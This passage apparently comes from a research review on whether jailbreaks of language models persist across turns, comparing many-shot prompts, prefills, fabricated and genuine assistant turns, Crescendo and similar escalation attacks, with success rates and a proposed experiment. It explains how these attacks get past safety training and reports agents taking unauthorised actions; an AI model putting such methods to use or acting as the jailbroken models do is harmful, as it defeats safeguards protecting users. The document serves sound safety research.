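A smaller value on the left means a more probable reply. C sets how unlikely the reply is at the start, α sets how fast added examples make it more likely, and K is the level the curve approaches. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the first term. Ordinary safety training mainly increased C and left α about the same, so an attacker needed more examples but could still succeed with a long enough prompt.

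Anil and colleagues found similar curves when models learned harmless tasks from examples, which makes imitation a natural explanation. But a Bayesian reader can also produce a power law, so we can't tell from the curve's shape which account is right. Under the counting rule given earlier, which fits both accounts, the probability of compliance after n compliant answers and no refusals is (1 + n)/(20 + n). Its negative logarithm is close to 19/n when n is large, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

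The curve is evidence against the simpler Bayesian example with only two kinds of speaker, in which three compliant turns are nearly conclusive. The effect depends on hundreds of examples, which suggests a more gradual process. Part of that process may be unrelated to the model's willingness to comply, because the law describes the probability of a particular reply, and the model also learns that reply's length and style from the examples.

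Later results are much weaker. Miao and colleagues ran the attack with 128 invented exchanges, or 16 for the two Llama 3 models because of their shorter context windows. It succeeded on 6.7% of requests on average, ranging from none on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 23.5% on a DeepSeek model. They suggest that long lists of openly harmful examples are more likely to set off safety filters, but did not test this. They also ran the attack as a baseline to compare with their own method, and used a strict standard for success.

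The 128 compliant exchanges were far less effective than one invented reply on the right subject. Neither simple pattern-counting nor simple inference about character predicts this result. Developers may have trained newer models against the many-shot format, or the models may find so many compliant replies suspicious, which would limit the effect of repetition.

The standard many-shot prompt is a single user message that contains an imitation dialogue, with speaker names written as text. Its invented replies lack the assistant's role markers, so strictly they are not assistant turns. The attack shows what a long run of examples can do, but it is weaker evidence of whether a model treats earlier compliance as its own.

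### Why a prefill tests less

Meng and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A prefill supplies those tokens, so a successful prefill is weak evidence that the model will also comply with the next request, when it writes the first tokens itself.

Part of a prefill's effect may come from its position. In a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 11B, Meng and colleagues found that the opening of a harmful answer became more probable when a harmless paragraph preceded it, even though the two did not fit together. The paragraph showed no willingness to break rules, so the increase is hard to explain as imitation of compliance or as inference about a rule-breaking character.

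Meng and colleagues' partial-answer attack puts the invented opening in a finished assistant message instead of a prefill, and the user asks the model to continue. On AdvBench, with one attempt per request, this succeeded 91% of the time on Gemma 2 9B and 57% on Llama 3 8B, but 13% on GPT-4o and never on Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that developers had already patched the weakness in some models. The rates also reflect the replaced system message and the other additions, and they ran no matching test with an ordinary prefill. The results therefore don't show how much moving the opening to a past turn reduced the effect.

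### What a test of persistence would need

All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and nearly all scored a single final answer on a subject the history had already introduced. Many of the follow-ups ask for more detail, so they can't be sent in a fresh conversation to get the baseline that a measure of persistence needs. The fabricated reply may also have supplied part of the answer. Fabricating a compliant reply on one subject and then making a self-contained request on another would be more informative.

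None of the studies properly compares fabricated turns with genuine ones. Jigsaw Puzzles comes closest. Yang and colleagues ran the fragment attack once with live replies and once with typical replies collected from earlier runs. The two versions gave similar results on three models, but with the prewritten replies the success rate fell from 52.7% to 44.5% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 66.8% to 17.6% on GPT-4o. However, Yang and colleagues describe the prewritten version as a simulated conversation inside a single-turn input, so the model may have received it in a different format. The replies were also mostly acknowledgements that a fragment had arrived, rather than answers to harmful requests.

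Response Attack could have included a genuine-turn condition with little extra work. The reworded request alone succeeded almost half the time, so the target model had already written its own harmful replies to many of the requests. Miao and colleagues could have kept those replies, substituted invented replies to the same requests, and compared the results using a follow-up that made sense after both. The comparison would have to exclude requests that the model refused at first, since those are probably harder and would lower the success rate only for invented replies.

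## Studies of persistence after a real jailbreak

To measure persistence with genuine turns, a researcher jailbreaks a model, keeps the reply it wrote, and then asks for something else. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, did this with 15 models. (They are a different team from the one behind *Jigsaw Puzzles*.)

### A second request after the first

Yang and colleagues tried four attacks with each of HarmBench's 320 test requests. GCG attaches a string of characters optimised to draw out an agreeable reply. PAIR and TAP have another model rewrite the request until the target answers, and AutoDAN evolves new prompts from human-written jailbreaks. After each attack, whether or not it had worked, they tried ten unrelated harmful requests, each as the second message in its own copy of the conversation, for a total of 3,200 follow-ups per model and attack. Where the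 attack had worked, they also asked up to eleven related questions, such as one asking for more detail.

On average, the models answered 20% to 29% of the unrelated follow-ups, depending on the attack, and 53% to 65% of the related ones. The rates varied widely between models; after GCG, Llama 2 13B answered 3% of the unrelated requests and Zephyr answered 66%. All 15 models date from 2023 or the first half of 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

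The figure for related questions is hard to interpret. Some of the questions are harmless in themselves, such as whether a quoted passage is accurate. A quarter of the original requests were for copyrighted text, and for those the judge had instructions to count any answer as a violation. The related questions also have no baseline in a fresh conversation.

Yang and colleagues could have measured a baseline for the unrelated requests but did not. *HarmBench* (2024) provides a rough substitute, because it reports how often 13 of the 15 models answered the same 320 requests when asked plainly. The average is 24%. After GCG, PAIR and TAP, those 13 models answered 22% to 23% of the unrelated follow-ups, and after AutoDAN they answered 32%. The results come from separate experiments, possibly with different settings, but they suggest that GCG, PAIR and TAP did not make the models more willing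 to answer unrelated requests on average.

However, these averages include conversations in which the first attack failed. Yang and colleagues separately report how often a follow-up succeeded after a failed first attack, which was 9% to 11% on average. They do not state the denominator, but it must be the number of follow-ups to failed attacks. For Claude 3 Sonnet after AutoDAN, for instance, the figure is 2.57%, while the success rate for all follow-ups is 2.56%. That would be impossible if both were shares of all follow-ups, since the first counts only some of the successes.

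This makes it possible to work out the rate after a successful attack, which they do not report. If s is the share of first attacks that succeeded, then

rate for all follow-ups = s × (rate after success) + (1 − s) × (rate after failure).

For Vicuna 7B after GCG, s is 62%, the overall rate is 16.8% and the rate after failure is 7.2%, so the rate after success is about 23%. Doing the same for every model and averaging gives the third column below.

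| Attack | First request answered | Unrelated follow-up answered, after success | Unrelated follow-up answered, after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 46% | 37% | 9% |
| PAIR | 38% | 36% | 11% |
| TAP | 43% | 35% | 10% |
| AutoDAN | 44% | 48% | 10% |

With every attack, every model answered unrelated requests more often after a successful first attack than after a failed one, except Claude 3 Sonnet after AutoDAN, where just one first attack had succeeded. For the 13 models with a rough baseline of 24%, the rate after a success was 34% to 35% with three of the attacks and 54% with AutoDAN, and the rate after a failure was 9% to 11%. A success seems to make later compliance more likely and a failure less likely, and the two effects roughly cancel in the overall average.

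### The reported gain

Yang and colleagues also report what they call a "free lunch" for the attacker, which is the share of the 320 requests that the model failed to answer in the first round but answered at least once as an unrelated follow-up. This gain averaged 9 to 12 percentage points. The follow-ups come from the same 320 requests, so each request gets about ten chances in the second round.

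Ten tries at each request could produce a gain of this size even if the jailbreak did not persist. After GCG, 54% of requests were still unanswered, so a gain of 9 points means that about 17% of those requests succeeded at least once. An independent 2% chance of success on each try would be enough to produce that. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of follow-ups per conversation from 10 to 200 for two of the models, the gain almost doubled, as one would expect from extra tries. The gain would have been much larger if every request had a 2% chance, so some requests must be far harder than others.

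The gain isn't comparable with the follow-up rates in the table, because it counts requests with at least one success among several attempts, while the rates count individual answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends stating which of these a percentage counts. To show that the gain comes from the earlier jailbreak, the researchers would have needed to make each unanswered request ten times in fresh conversations and count the requests that succeeded at least once.

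### The prompt, the reply and selection

The difference between 37% and 9% after GCG may not be an effect of the model's own reply, because the prompt that produced the reply is still in the context. Suppose that half of all jailbreak prompts work on 80% of requests and the other half on 10%, that a prompt works just as well on a later request, and that the model's replies have no influence. The second request then succeeds 72% of the time after a success and 23% of the time after a failure, because a success makes it more likely that the context contains one of the stronger prompts.

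AutoDAN's results fit this explanation. Its prompts are derived from general-purpose jailbreaks, which often tell the model how to behave from then on, and it has the highest rate after success. A GCG string is tuned to a particular request, so there is less reason to expect it to help with the next one, although such strings sometimes work on other requests. The 11 points by which success after GCG exceeds the rough baseline may therefore be due more to the reply.

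Failed AutoDAN prompts also stayed in the context, and the follow-up rate after them was only 10%. Either those prompts were weak or the model's refusal counteracted them, and the data don't show which.

Studies that follow up only on successful jailbreaks also have a selection problem. The conversations they follow up come disproportionately from strong prompts and, if they pool models, from models that are easy to persuade. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) measures persistence this way, counting second-turn successes only among requests whose first attack worked. The table compares each model with itself, so easily persuaded models don't bias the comparison, but differences between prompts still can.

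Selection is probably severe in the longest conversations that Yang and colleagues tested. Two Llama 2 models answered only 3% to 4% of unrelated second requests after GCG, but about 80% of third requests and, with one exception, nearly as many of the fourth and fifth. The later rates apparently cover only conversations where the second request succeeded, which for the 7B model would be about 120 out of 3,200. The jump resembles the one after the second compliant turn in the earlier Bayesian example, but it could also occur because the conversations left after two rounds of selection had unusually strong prompts.

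### With and without a history

*Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2025) includes a comparison with a fresh conversation, which Yang and colleagues left out. Kumarappan and Mujoo used GPT-5 to write 1,500 sets of five messages that lead from mild questions to a harmful request. The tested model either received all five messages in turn and wrote its own replies, or received only the last message.

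| Model | Illegal activities, with history | Without | Offensive content, with history | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.5% | 0.7% | 97.4% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 27.4% | 66.0% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 28.9% | 84.6% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.1% | 11.6% | 68.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 14.4% | 11.8% | 80.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

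History made a large difference to requests about illegal activities on most of the OpenAI models. It also lowered success in three cases. On GPT-5 mini, success with offensive content fell by about 11 points, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two conditions do not overlap. The fall of about 8 points on GPT-4o is less certain because the intervals just touch. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, successes fell from 13 to 2 in a thousand attempts.

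Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that safety training may treat the two categories differently. In their preliminary tests, more mentions of the sensitive topic led to more refusals, which may also help explain the falls. The model's own replies may have mattered too, because after explaining an offensive belief for several turns, presumably with some criticism, it has its own careful answers to imitate. Those answers are also evidence that the speaker is responsible, so the falls are not evidence for one account over the other.

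The success rates for offensive content depend on a crude rule. The judge was instructed to count a reply as a success if it contained quotation marks or double asterisks, which were taken as signs of the requested article. Kumarappan and Mujoo concede that this could inflate the rates, but they reviewed answers by hand and saw no material effect on the trends.

These results measure how context affects refusals, and only indirectly measure persistence. A model would answer most of the early questions anyway, so the history contains no jailbreak that could persist. The single-message condition removes not only the model's replies but also the user's earlier messages, which build up a legitimate-sounding purpose. That purpose may account for much of the increase on requests about illegal activities, even though the last message repeats the excuse.

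### Replies that feed later replies

Kumarappan and Mujoo explain their attack by the foot-in-the-door effect, the finding in psychology that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Foot-In-The-Door*, extend the analogy by describing models as undergoing "self-corruption". Their attack makes a series of increasingly harmful requests. If the model refuses one, the attack deletes the exchange and either inserts an intermediate request or asks the model to revise its previous answer to fit the question better. With twelve levels and three attempts, the attack succeeded on 94% of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, another test set, averaged across seven models.

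Weng and colleagues scored the harmfulness of the replies at each level and found that the average rose from 2.3 out of 5 at the first level to 4.2 at the twelfth. They take this as a sign that the model's alignment weakens over time. But the requests also become more harmful at each level, so the replies would probably become more harmful even if every request opened a new conversation. Without that comparison, the rise doesn't show that one reply affected the next.

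The tests that removed parts of the attack are more informative. Without the step that revises weak answers, the success rate fell from 98% to 79% on Llama 3 8B and from 95% to 75% on Qwen2 7B, but stayed at 92% on Llama 3.1 8B. For some models, a more compliant reply in the history may make the model more likely to comply again. However, the revision step also adds a user message urging the model to be consistent, which could have its own effect.

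Weng and colleagues also shortened the histories and found that keeping the last few exchanges worked better than keeping the first few and then jumping to the final request. They attribute this to smooth escalation. The later exchanges are also closer in subject to the final request and contain more of the harmful material, so the result fits the evidence from Response Attack that the content of an earlier answer matters.

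One of their experiments took conversations that had jailbroken Llama 3.1 8B and gave them to other models, so the assistant turns came from a different model. These conversations succeeded on 76% of requests with Mistral 7B, 74% with Qwen2 7B and 70% with GPT-4o mini, compared with 95% or 96% when the attack ran directly against those models. The gap of 20 to 25 points shouldn't be attributed to authorship, because a live attack adapts its requests whenever the target refuses, while a borrowed conversation was adapted to a different model. The experiment provides stronger evidence that replies from another model can sustain a high rate of rule-breaking.

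Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, present a similar attack, STAR, as a diagnostic tool. STAR gives the target an expert role and a softened version of the harmful request, then continues for up to seven turns. It replaces refusals in the history with harmless stand-ins, so some of the earlier turns are fabricated. On Llama 3 8B, the full attack succeeded on 94% of JailbreakBench requests. Removing the history, so that the model saw each message by itself, lowered success by 25.5 points to about 68%, a larger drop than any other change they tried. Most of the attack's success therefore came from the role, the softer wording and the repeated attempts.

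Li and colleagues also kept the final request fixed and edited what came before it. Reordering the earlier passages substantially reduced compliance. Neither the counting rule nor the simple Bayesian rule described earlier predicts this, since both depend only on the number of compliant and non-compliant turns. But reordering also makes the story incoherent, and a model may follow an incoherent story less readily for reasons unrelated to safety. Keeping only the last two passages led to less compliance than keeping only the last one, which is hard to reconcile with the view that each compliant turn adds to the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle passages become noise without the opening.

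Inserting a refusal reduced compliance wherever it appeared, and did so most when it came late or replaced the opening passage. This is the recovery test described earlier, with the same refusal inserted into every conversation. The result suggests that a jailbroken model can partly recover, contrary to the strongest version of the Waluigi argument. But the examples that Li and colleagues print are scenes from a narrative, so a refusal interrupts the story as well as showing an assistant that refuses, and either could reduce compliance. Inserting a harmless sentence that was equally irrelevant to the story would have separated the two effects.

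Li and colleagues call the dialogue history a "state transition operator" and say that the model's replies reinforce one another. Their internal measurements point to a smaller role for the replies. They tracked activity along a direction inside Llama 3 8B that earlier research had linked to refusing. At the final layer, this activity was 2.35 for the plain harmful request, 0.13 after STAR's first turn, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. About 94% of the fall had happened by the end of the first turn, when the model had little or no compliance of its own to build on. Li and colleagues attribute this initial jump to the role and the framing. They also offer a Bayesian interpretation but do not test it against imitation.

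In much longer conversations, the harmfulness of the latest message explains less of the model's behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used a simulated user and found that the share of safe replies fell from nearly all at the start to roughly 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. After about 30 to 40 levels, at least half of the user's messages were safe for much of the remaining conversation, but the assistant's replies stayed less safe and got worse near the end. If the model were responding only to the latest message, its replies should have improved as the messages did. The paper suggests that earlier unsafe replies may reinforce later ones, but cautions that the pattern does not show that accumulated context is the only cause. A message that looks safe in isolation can also prompt the assistant to continue with something harmful.

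## Relabelling and replacing assistant turns in jailbroken conversations

A researcher can test how much a jailbreak depends on the model's own replies by keeping the text of a jailbroken conversation and changing how the model receives those replies. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) did this with five conversations. It is the study closest to a direct test, although it does not compare replies written by different authors.

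### Five conversations with altered histories

Bullwinkel and colleagues attacked two versions of Llama 3 8B with Crescendo, which approaches a forbidden goal through mild questions that each build on the model's previous reply. One version was the original, and the other had been hardened with circuit breakers, extra training that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. In earlier work, circuit breakers had cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8% on average. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54% of the time against the hardened model, compared with 64% against the original. For closer study, the team carried out five successful attacks on the hardened model by hand, and the same five conversations also work on the original.

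The last reply in each conversation contains the forbidden material. Bullwinkel and colleagues kept that reply fixed, changed what came before it, and recorded the model's internal activity over the reply's tokens. They used a probe, a small classifier trained on such activity, to estimate how much of the reply the model represented as harmful.

| What came before the final reply | Share of the reply that the probe classed as harmful |
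|---|---|
| The full conversation | Low |
| The same history as a single user message | Nearly the same |
| The full conversation with the model's earlier replies masked | Higher in some conversations, little changed in others |
| A direct request for the forbidden material | Much higher |

To build the probe, they ran 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges through each model. At a chosen layer, the model represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe uses this list to predict whether the token came from a harmful or a harmless exchange. It was correct for 99.7% of test tokens on the original model and 99.9% on the hardened one.

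These accuracies probably overstate how well the probe works. Bullwinkel and colleagues appear to have divided the data by token, so tokens from the same reply could fall in both the training set and the test set. They also trained the probe only on single-turn exchanges, and they acknowledge that it may respond to some other difference between those exchanges and a long conversation rather than to the model's representation of harm. The comparison between the first two rows is more reliable because only the role markers differ.

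Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the models don't give assistant messages more weight than user messages with the same content. They also had the hardened model write a new final reply after the relabelled history. The model produced the forbidden material in four of the five conversations and refused in the fifth, which was about firearms.

Relabelling barely changed how the model represented the existing firearms reply, yet the model refused to write such a reply itself, so the internal readings don't reliably show whether it will comply. A model's first few words usually determine whether it refuses, while the probe's figure covers a whole reply that already complies. The role markers could therefore affect whether the model complies without changing the figure much.

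With four successes in five, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate also runs from 28% to 99%. The team chose conversations that had already succeeded, so some might fail on a second attempt even in their original format. Rerunning the originals would show how many failures to attribute to relabelling.

### What masking removes

Masking stops the final reply from drawing directly on the model's earlier replies. In one conversation, about making an illegal drug, masking raised the share of the final reply that the probe classed as harmful, so the earlier replies had apparently helped make the final one look harmless. Masking had much less effect in other conversations, where Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect the user's messages were the main influence.

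The mask removes a reply's content along with its label, so it can't show whether the model treats the reply as its own. It may also not remove all of the content, because if it applied only while the model produced its final reply, the model's representations of later user messages could still carry information from the masked replies. A small effect of masking is therefore weak evidence that the replies were unimportant.

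In the clearest result, the probe rated the same final reply as much more harmful after a direct request than after a gradual conversation. In most cases, restoring even one earlier exchange sharply reduced the share of replies classed as harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that Crescendo works because no single message contains an obviously harmful request, so the model keeps representing the conversation as benign and does not refuse.

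This explanation doesn't require the model to imitate earlier compliance or infer that the speaker is a rule-breaker. The early turns in a Crescendo conversation are mild, so they contain little rule-breaking to imitate or learn from. If the model represents the whole exchange as harmless, it presumably hasn't concluded that the speaker is a rule-breaker. The result might differ for a history that opens with flagrant compliance, the case that matters most for persistence.

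### When the label matters

Removing the assistant label had little effect in Response Attack too. Both results seem to count against character inference, unless the model recognises an assistant's reply by its style.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how models represent the source of a text. They placed the same passages of web text between different role markers and trained probes to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the probes to an ordinary conversation about gardening that included the model's written reasoning.

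The probes assigned an average probability of 85% to the passage being the model's reasoning when it had the correct markers, and 83% when it had none. When Ye and colleagues put the whole conversation inside a user message, the average was again 85%, with only 2% for user text, so the passage's style affected the probes more than its label did.

This example comes from one conversation with gpt-oss-20b, and reasoning has an unusually recognisable style, but Ye and colleagues report similar results for other roles and models. If those results hold for Llama 3, relabelling a reply changes its markers but not who the model takes the speaker to be. The relabelled reply could then still serve as evidence of the assistant's character, and the results from Bullwinkel and colleagues would not count against that account.

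Labels do affect some models in some settings. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a history of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports and then asked unrelated, harmless questions. The advice appeared either in fabricated assistant turns or as tool output. In some conversations, the user also asked the model to continue the style and attitude of the earlier answers.

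Without that instruction, the model gave a harmful answer to at most 4.8% of the later questions, wherever the advice had appeared. With the instruction, the rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by about 45 percentage points for both assistant turns and tool outputs. On Grok 4.1, the rate reached 35% after assistant turns with financial advice and 19% after those with sports advice, but stayed below 2% after tool outputs.

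Grok's results could mean that it treats only assistant turns as evidence about itself. They could also mean that it has learned not to take its behaviour from tool outputs, which developers have good reason to teach it. Liu and colleagues note that the two histories differ in structure as well as role, and that ordinary instruction-following may explain the large effect of the request to continue.

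The low rates without the instruction are harder to explain by strong character inference. Eight pieces of reckless advice in the assistant's turns should suggest a reckless assistant, yet they hardly affected answers on other subjects. In a separate test on Gemini, Liu and colleagues wrote the same advice as a series of prompts and responses within one user message, ending with a blank for the next response. This produced harmful answers about 30 points more often than presenting the advice as documents. The unfinished pattern seems to have influenced Gemini more than actual assistant turns did, which fits the imitation account.

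These experiments measure bad advice on harmless questions, and every history in them is fabricated, so they don't show how a model would treat a later forbidden request. The effect also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues found no difference between the prompt-and-response format and documents on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5.

### Changing the prompt or the author

A jailbreak prompt that stays in the context can sustain rule-breaking alone, so a test of whether authorship matters has to control for it. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) removed the earliest user messages from gradual jailbreaks and had the model write new replies to the rest. On average, about half of the messages were enough to reach the same point. Much of those attacks' effect therefore came from the later user messages and the replies they drew out.

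Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Each agent resumed a half-finished task with either a jailbreak prompt or a harmless equivalent in its history, while the rest of the history stayed the same. It then received either a neutral reminder or a reminder to check safety and permissions. In the riskier version of each task, the agent had a chance to do something unauthorised, such as altering a record.

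Qwen3-14B took the unauthorised action after both kinds of reminder in 86% of these comparisons, and Qwen3.6-27B did so in 1%. The roughly 768 comparisons per agent cover 192 tasks, each with two stopping points and two versions of the prompt. The rates therefore combine conversations that kept the jailbreak prompt with those that did not, and don't measure the prompt's effect. The steps before each stopping point were all authorised, so the history contained no earlier rule-breaking that could persist. The method would suit a study of persistence if the history included a compliant reply.

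Experiments that change who wrote the assistant turns have mostly done so to improve an attack. In *CHASE* (AAAI 2026), Hao, Li and colleagues had a model continue a compliant history made with a different model, and they report higher success rates than those of the attacks they compared it with. Success rates also stayed high when Weng and colleagues tested models on borrowed conversations, in which the compliant replies were not the model's own. A service that lets users switch models mid-conversation could have a similar effect without any editing, since the new model receives the old one's replies as its own. In agent tasks without a jailbreak, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most models drifted from their assigned goal when they continued a prewritten history, though GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning did not.

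None of these experiments shows whether the model's own replies would have had a stronger effect. No published study appears to compare how genuine and fabricated compliance affect later, unrelated requests.

### The missing experiment

Such a study could begin with several hundred conversations in which a jailbreak has led a model to answer one forbidden request. The researcher would prepare eight versions of each conversation, combining four kinds of earlier reply with two kinds of user message.

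The reply could be the model's own or a foreign one with the same content and length. It could also have the same content in a very different style, such as a much blunter one, or be neutral, neither complying nor refusing. The neutral reply would resemble the length-matched placeholders that *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) used on ordinary tasks. A refusal would not work as the neutral reply, because both accounts expect one refusal to make another more likely. The user message above the reply would be either the original jailbreak or a plain request for the same thing.

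Every version would end with a self-contained forbidden request on a different topic, with no jailbreak of its own. The researcher would also make that request in a fresh conversation as a baseline. A judge would score the answers without knowing which version they came from. An open-weight model would be the best one to test, because the researcher could control the exact tokens and keep hidden reasoning out of the comparison.

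In one of the eight versions, the model's own reply appears under a plain request instead of the message it originally answered. This makes the reply off-policy, so it counts as a fabricated turn even though the model wrote every word of it.

The average log-probability per token, the measure of mismatch described earlier, can almost miss this problem. Suppose the model begins a compliant reply 60% of the time after the jailbreak but 1% of the time after the plain request. If the rest of the reply is equally likely in both cases once it has begun, the whole reply is 60 times less likely under the plain request. Spread over 300 tokens, that lowers the average log-probability by only

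ln(60)/300 ≈ 0.014.

The researcher should therefore measure the opening of the reply separately.

If a model answers the plain request once in a hundred attempts, repeated sampling could produce an on-policy reply for this version. But these replies would come mainly from the requests that the model refuses least firmly, so comparing them with the other versions would introduce a new selection bias.

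Suppose the experiment gave the following invented results, and that the model answers the final request 10% of the time in a fresh conversation.

| Earlier reply | Final request answered, jailbreak kept | Final request answered, plain request instead |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 60% | 30% |
| Foreign, matched in content and length | 50% | 30% |
| Same content, unlike style | 45% | 25% |
| Neutral | 35% | 10% |

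The author effect, the difference between the first two rows, is 10 percentage points with the jailbreak in place and zero without it. The prompt effect, the difference between the columns, is 30 points for the model's own reply, 20 for the matched foreign reply and 25 for the neutral one. Compliance by another model still matters here, since the foreign reply raises the rate more than the neutral one does, by 15 points with the jailbreak and 20 without it.

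A real jailbroken conversation and a typical fabricated history differ in both authorship and the presence of the jailbreak, so the gap between their rates, 60% against 30%, shouldn't all be attributed to authorship. Changing the author first lowers the rate from 60% to 50%, and then removing the jailbreak lowers it to 30%. If the jailbreak is removed first, the rate falls straight to 30%, and changing the author has no further effect. The gap can't be divided in a single correct way because the effect of authorship depends on the prompt above the reply.

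If the model's own reply is more effective only under the message that produced it, the likely reason is that the reply fits its context. If it had scored 40% under the plain request, keeping its 10-point lead, the model's own wording would be the more likely reason. A lead of zero in both columns would mean that matched fabricated replies sustain rule-breaking as well as genuine ones. Even then, distinguishing imitation from character inference would require the tests of transfer, explanation and apparent authorship set out earlier.

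### How many conversations it would take

Even a 10-point author effect is easy to miss in a small study. Suppose the true rates are 50% and 60%, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number of conversations needed in each arm is approximately

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384.

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection, and the middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 conversations per arm would be enough, or around 3,100 for all eight versions. Detecting a difference between 50% and 55% would take about 1,560 conversations per arm.

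Showing that the author effect depends on the prompt takes more data than showing that it exists, because the researcher has to subtract one estimated difference from another, and the chance variation in all four rates adds up. With the invented results above, this requires about 710 conversations per arm.

Using every starting conversation in all eight versions would reduce these numbers, because some requests are easier than others and pairing removes much of that variation. If the model answered the final request only after its own reply in 20% of pairs and only after the foreign reply in 10%, about 230 pairs would be enough to detect the 10-point difference.

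Repeated follow-ups to the same starting conversation are a poorer substitute for new ones. With 39 starting conversations and ten follow-ups to each, the researcher would have 390 answers per arm. But if answers within a conversation had a correlation of 0.2, they would carry only as much information as

390 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 139

independent answers. The *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* study made about as many follow-ups for each model and attack as all eight versions would need, so an experiment of this size is practical. But its successful first attacks would have supplied only about 120 to 150 usable starting conversations per model and attack on average, which is too few for the paired comparison unless the researcher combines several attacks.

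## Changing the author of earlier turns in ordinary tasks

Researchers have changed the author of earlier turns in harmless tasks such as answering questions, writing code and shopping online. A model may do better or worse after another model's text because that text is more or less accurate than the model's own, or because it shows different habits. Authorship itself has an effect only if the model treats text differently because it did not write it.

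### Replacing replies with a placeholder

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* used 627 tasks of six kinds, including arithmetic, coding and database queries. A simulated user revealed each task piece by piece over several messages, and all five models did worse than when they received the whole task at once. To test whether the models' earlier replies contributed to the worse results, the researchers replayed 2,973 finished conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced every reply before the last with a one-word acknowledgement, and had the same model write a new final answer.

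The average score rose from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shorter history might have helped regardless of content, so for 264 conversations the researchers also repeated the acknowledgement until it matched the length of each original reply. The short version raised scores by .069 and the long version by .068, so shortening is unlikely to explain the gain, although the 95% confidence interval for the difference (−.039 to .035) does not rule out a length effect larger than the .027 gain in the full set.

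The average also combines gains and losses. Removing the replies raised scores by .223 on tasks that involve calling software functions but lowered them by .133 on coding, perhaps because later code builds on earlier code. It lowered DeepSeek V3.2's scores by .149 and raised those of the other four models. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

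In a second experiment, Turn Surgery, the researchers replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite every reply after it. They chose 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than when given the whole task at once. At least one replacement helped in 63.7% of these conversations, but on average, replacing the reply made no difference at 57.6% of the positions they tried.

The 63.7% is easy to overread, because each conversation had about six chances to improve. If simply rerunning a failed conversation produced a success 10% of the time, six independent attempts would produce at least one success in

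1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

of conversations. The observed figure for tasks with a right or wrong answer was 48.4%. The models ran at the setting meant to remove randomness, yet when the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential replacements, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Rerunning the unchanged conversations would show how much of the improvement came from the replacements.

These experiments show that the content of earlier replies matters, but they do not test whether the author matters. The placeholder removes a reply's content, style and author together, and it is itself a fabricated turn. Using the method on a jailbroken conversation would show how much the earlier compliant replies add to the effect of the user's messages.

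*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing authorship by using real conversations whose recorded replies were not written by the models being tested. Replacing those replies with a placeholder made the next answer modestly worse. When the history contained each model's own replies instead, replacing them with the placeholder often worked about as well as keeping them.

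The recorded replies therefore seem to have been slightly more useful than the models' own. But the users had written their messages in response to the recorded replies, and a complaint about one answer makes less sense after a different one. So in this experiment the recorded replies fitted the conversation better than the models' own, although fabricated turns usually fit worse.

### Exchanging the authors

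In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every reply except the last and a second model write the last one. They tried every combination of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two tests, and compared each result with the second model's performance when it had written the earlier replies itself. The user's messages were the same throughout.

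One test, Multi-IF, adds constraints on format or wording over three turns, and the model succeeds only if it meets all of them. Switching the author of the earlier replies changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. GPT-5 nano succeeded 33.3% of the time after its own replies and 46.5% after Claude Sonnet 4.5's, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 42.9% after its own replies to 35.4% after GPT-5 nano's. In the other test, CoQA, the model answers ten questions about a passage, and its last answer is scored by overlap with the correct one. The largest changes in this score were about 4 points out of 100 in either direction. At the 5% level, 18 of the 72 switches had a significant effect on Multi-IF and 16 did on CoQA. Chance alone would produce about four on each test.

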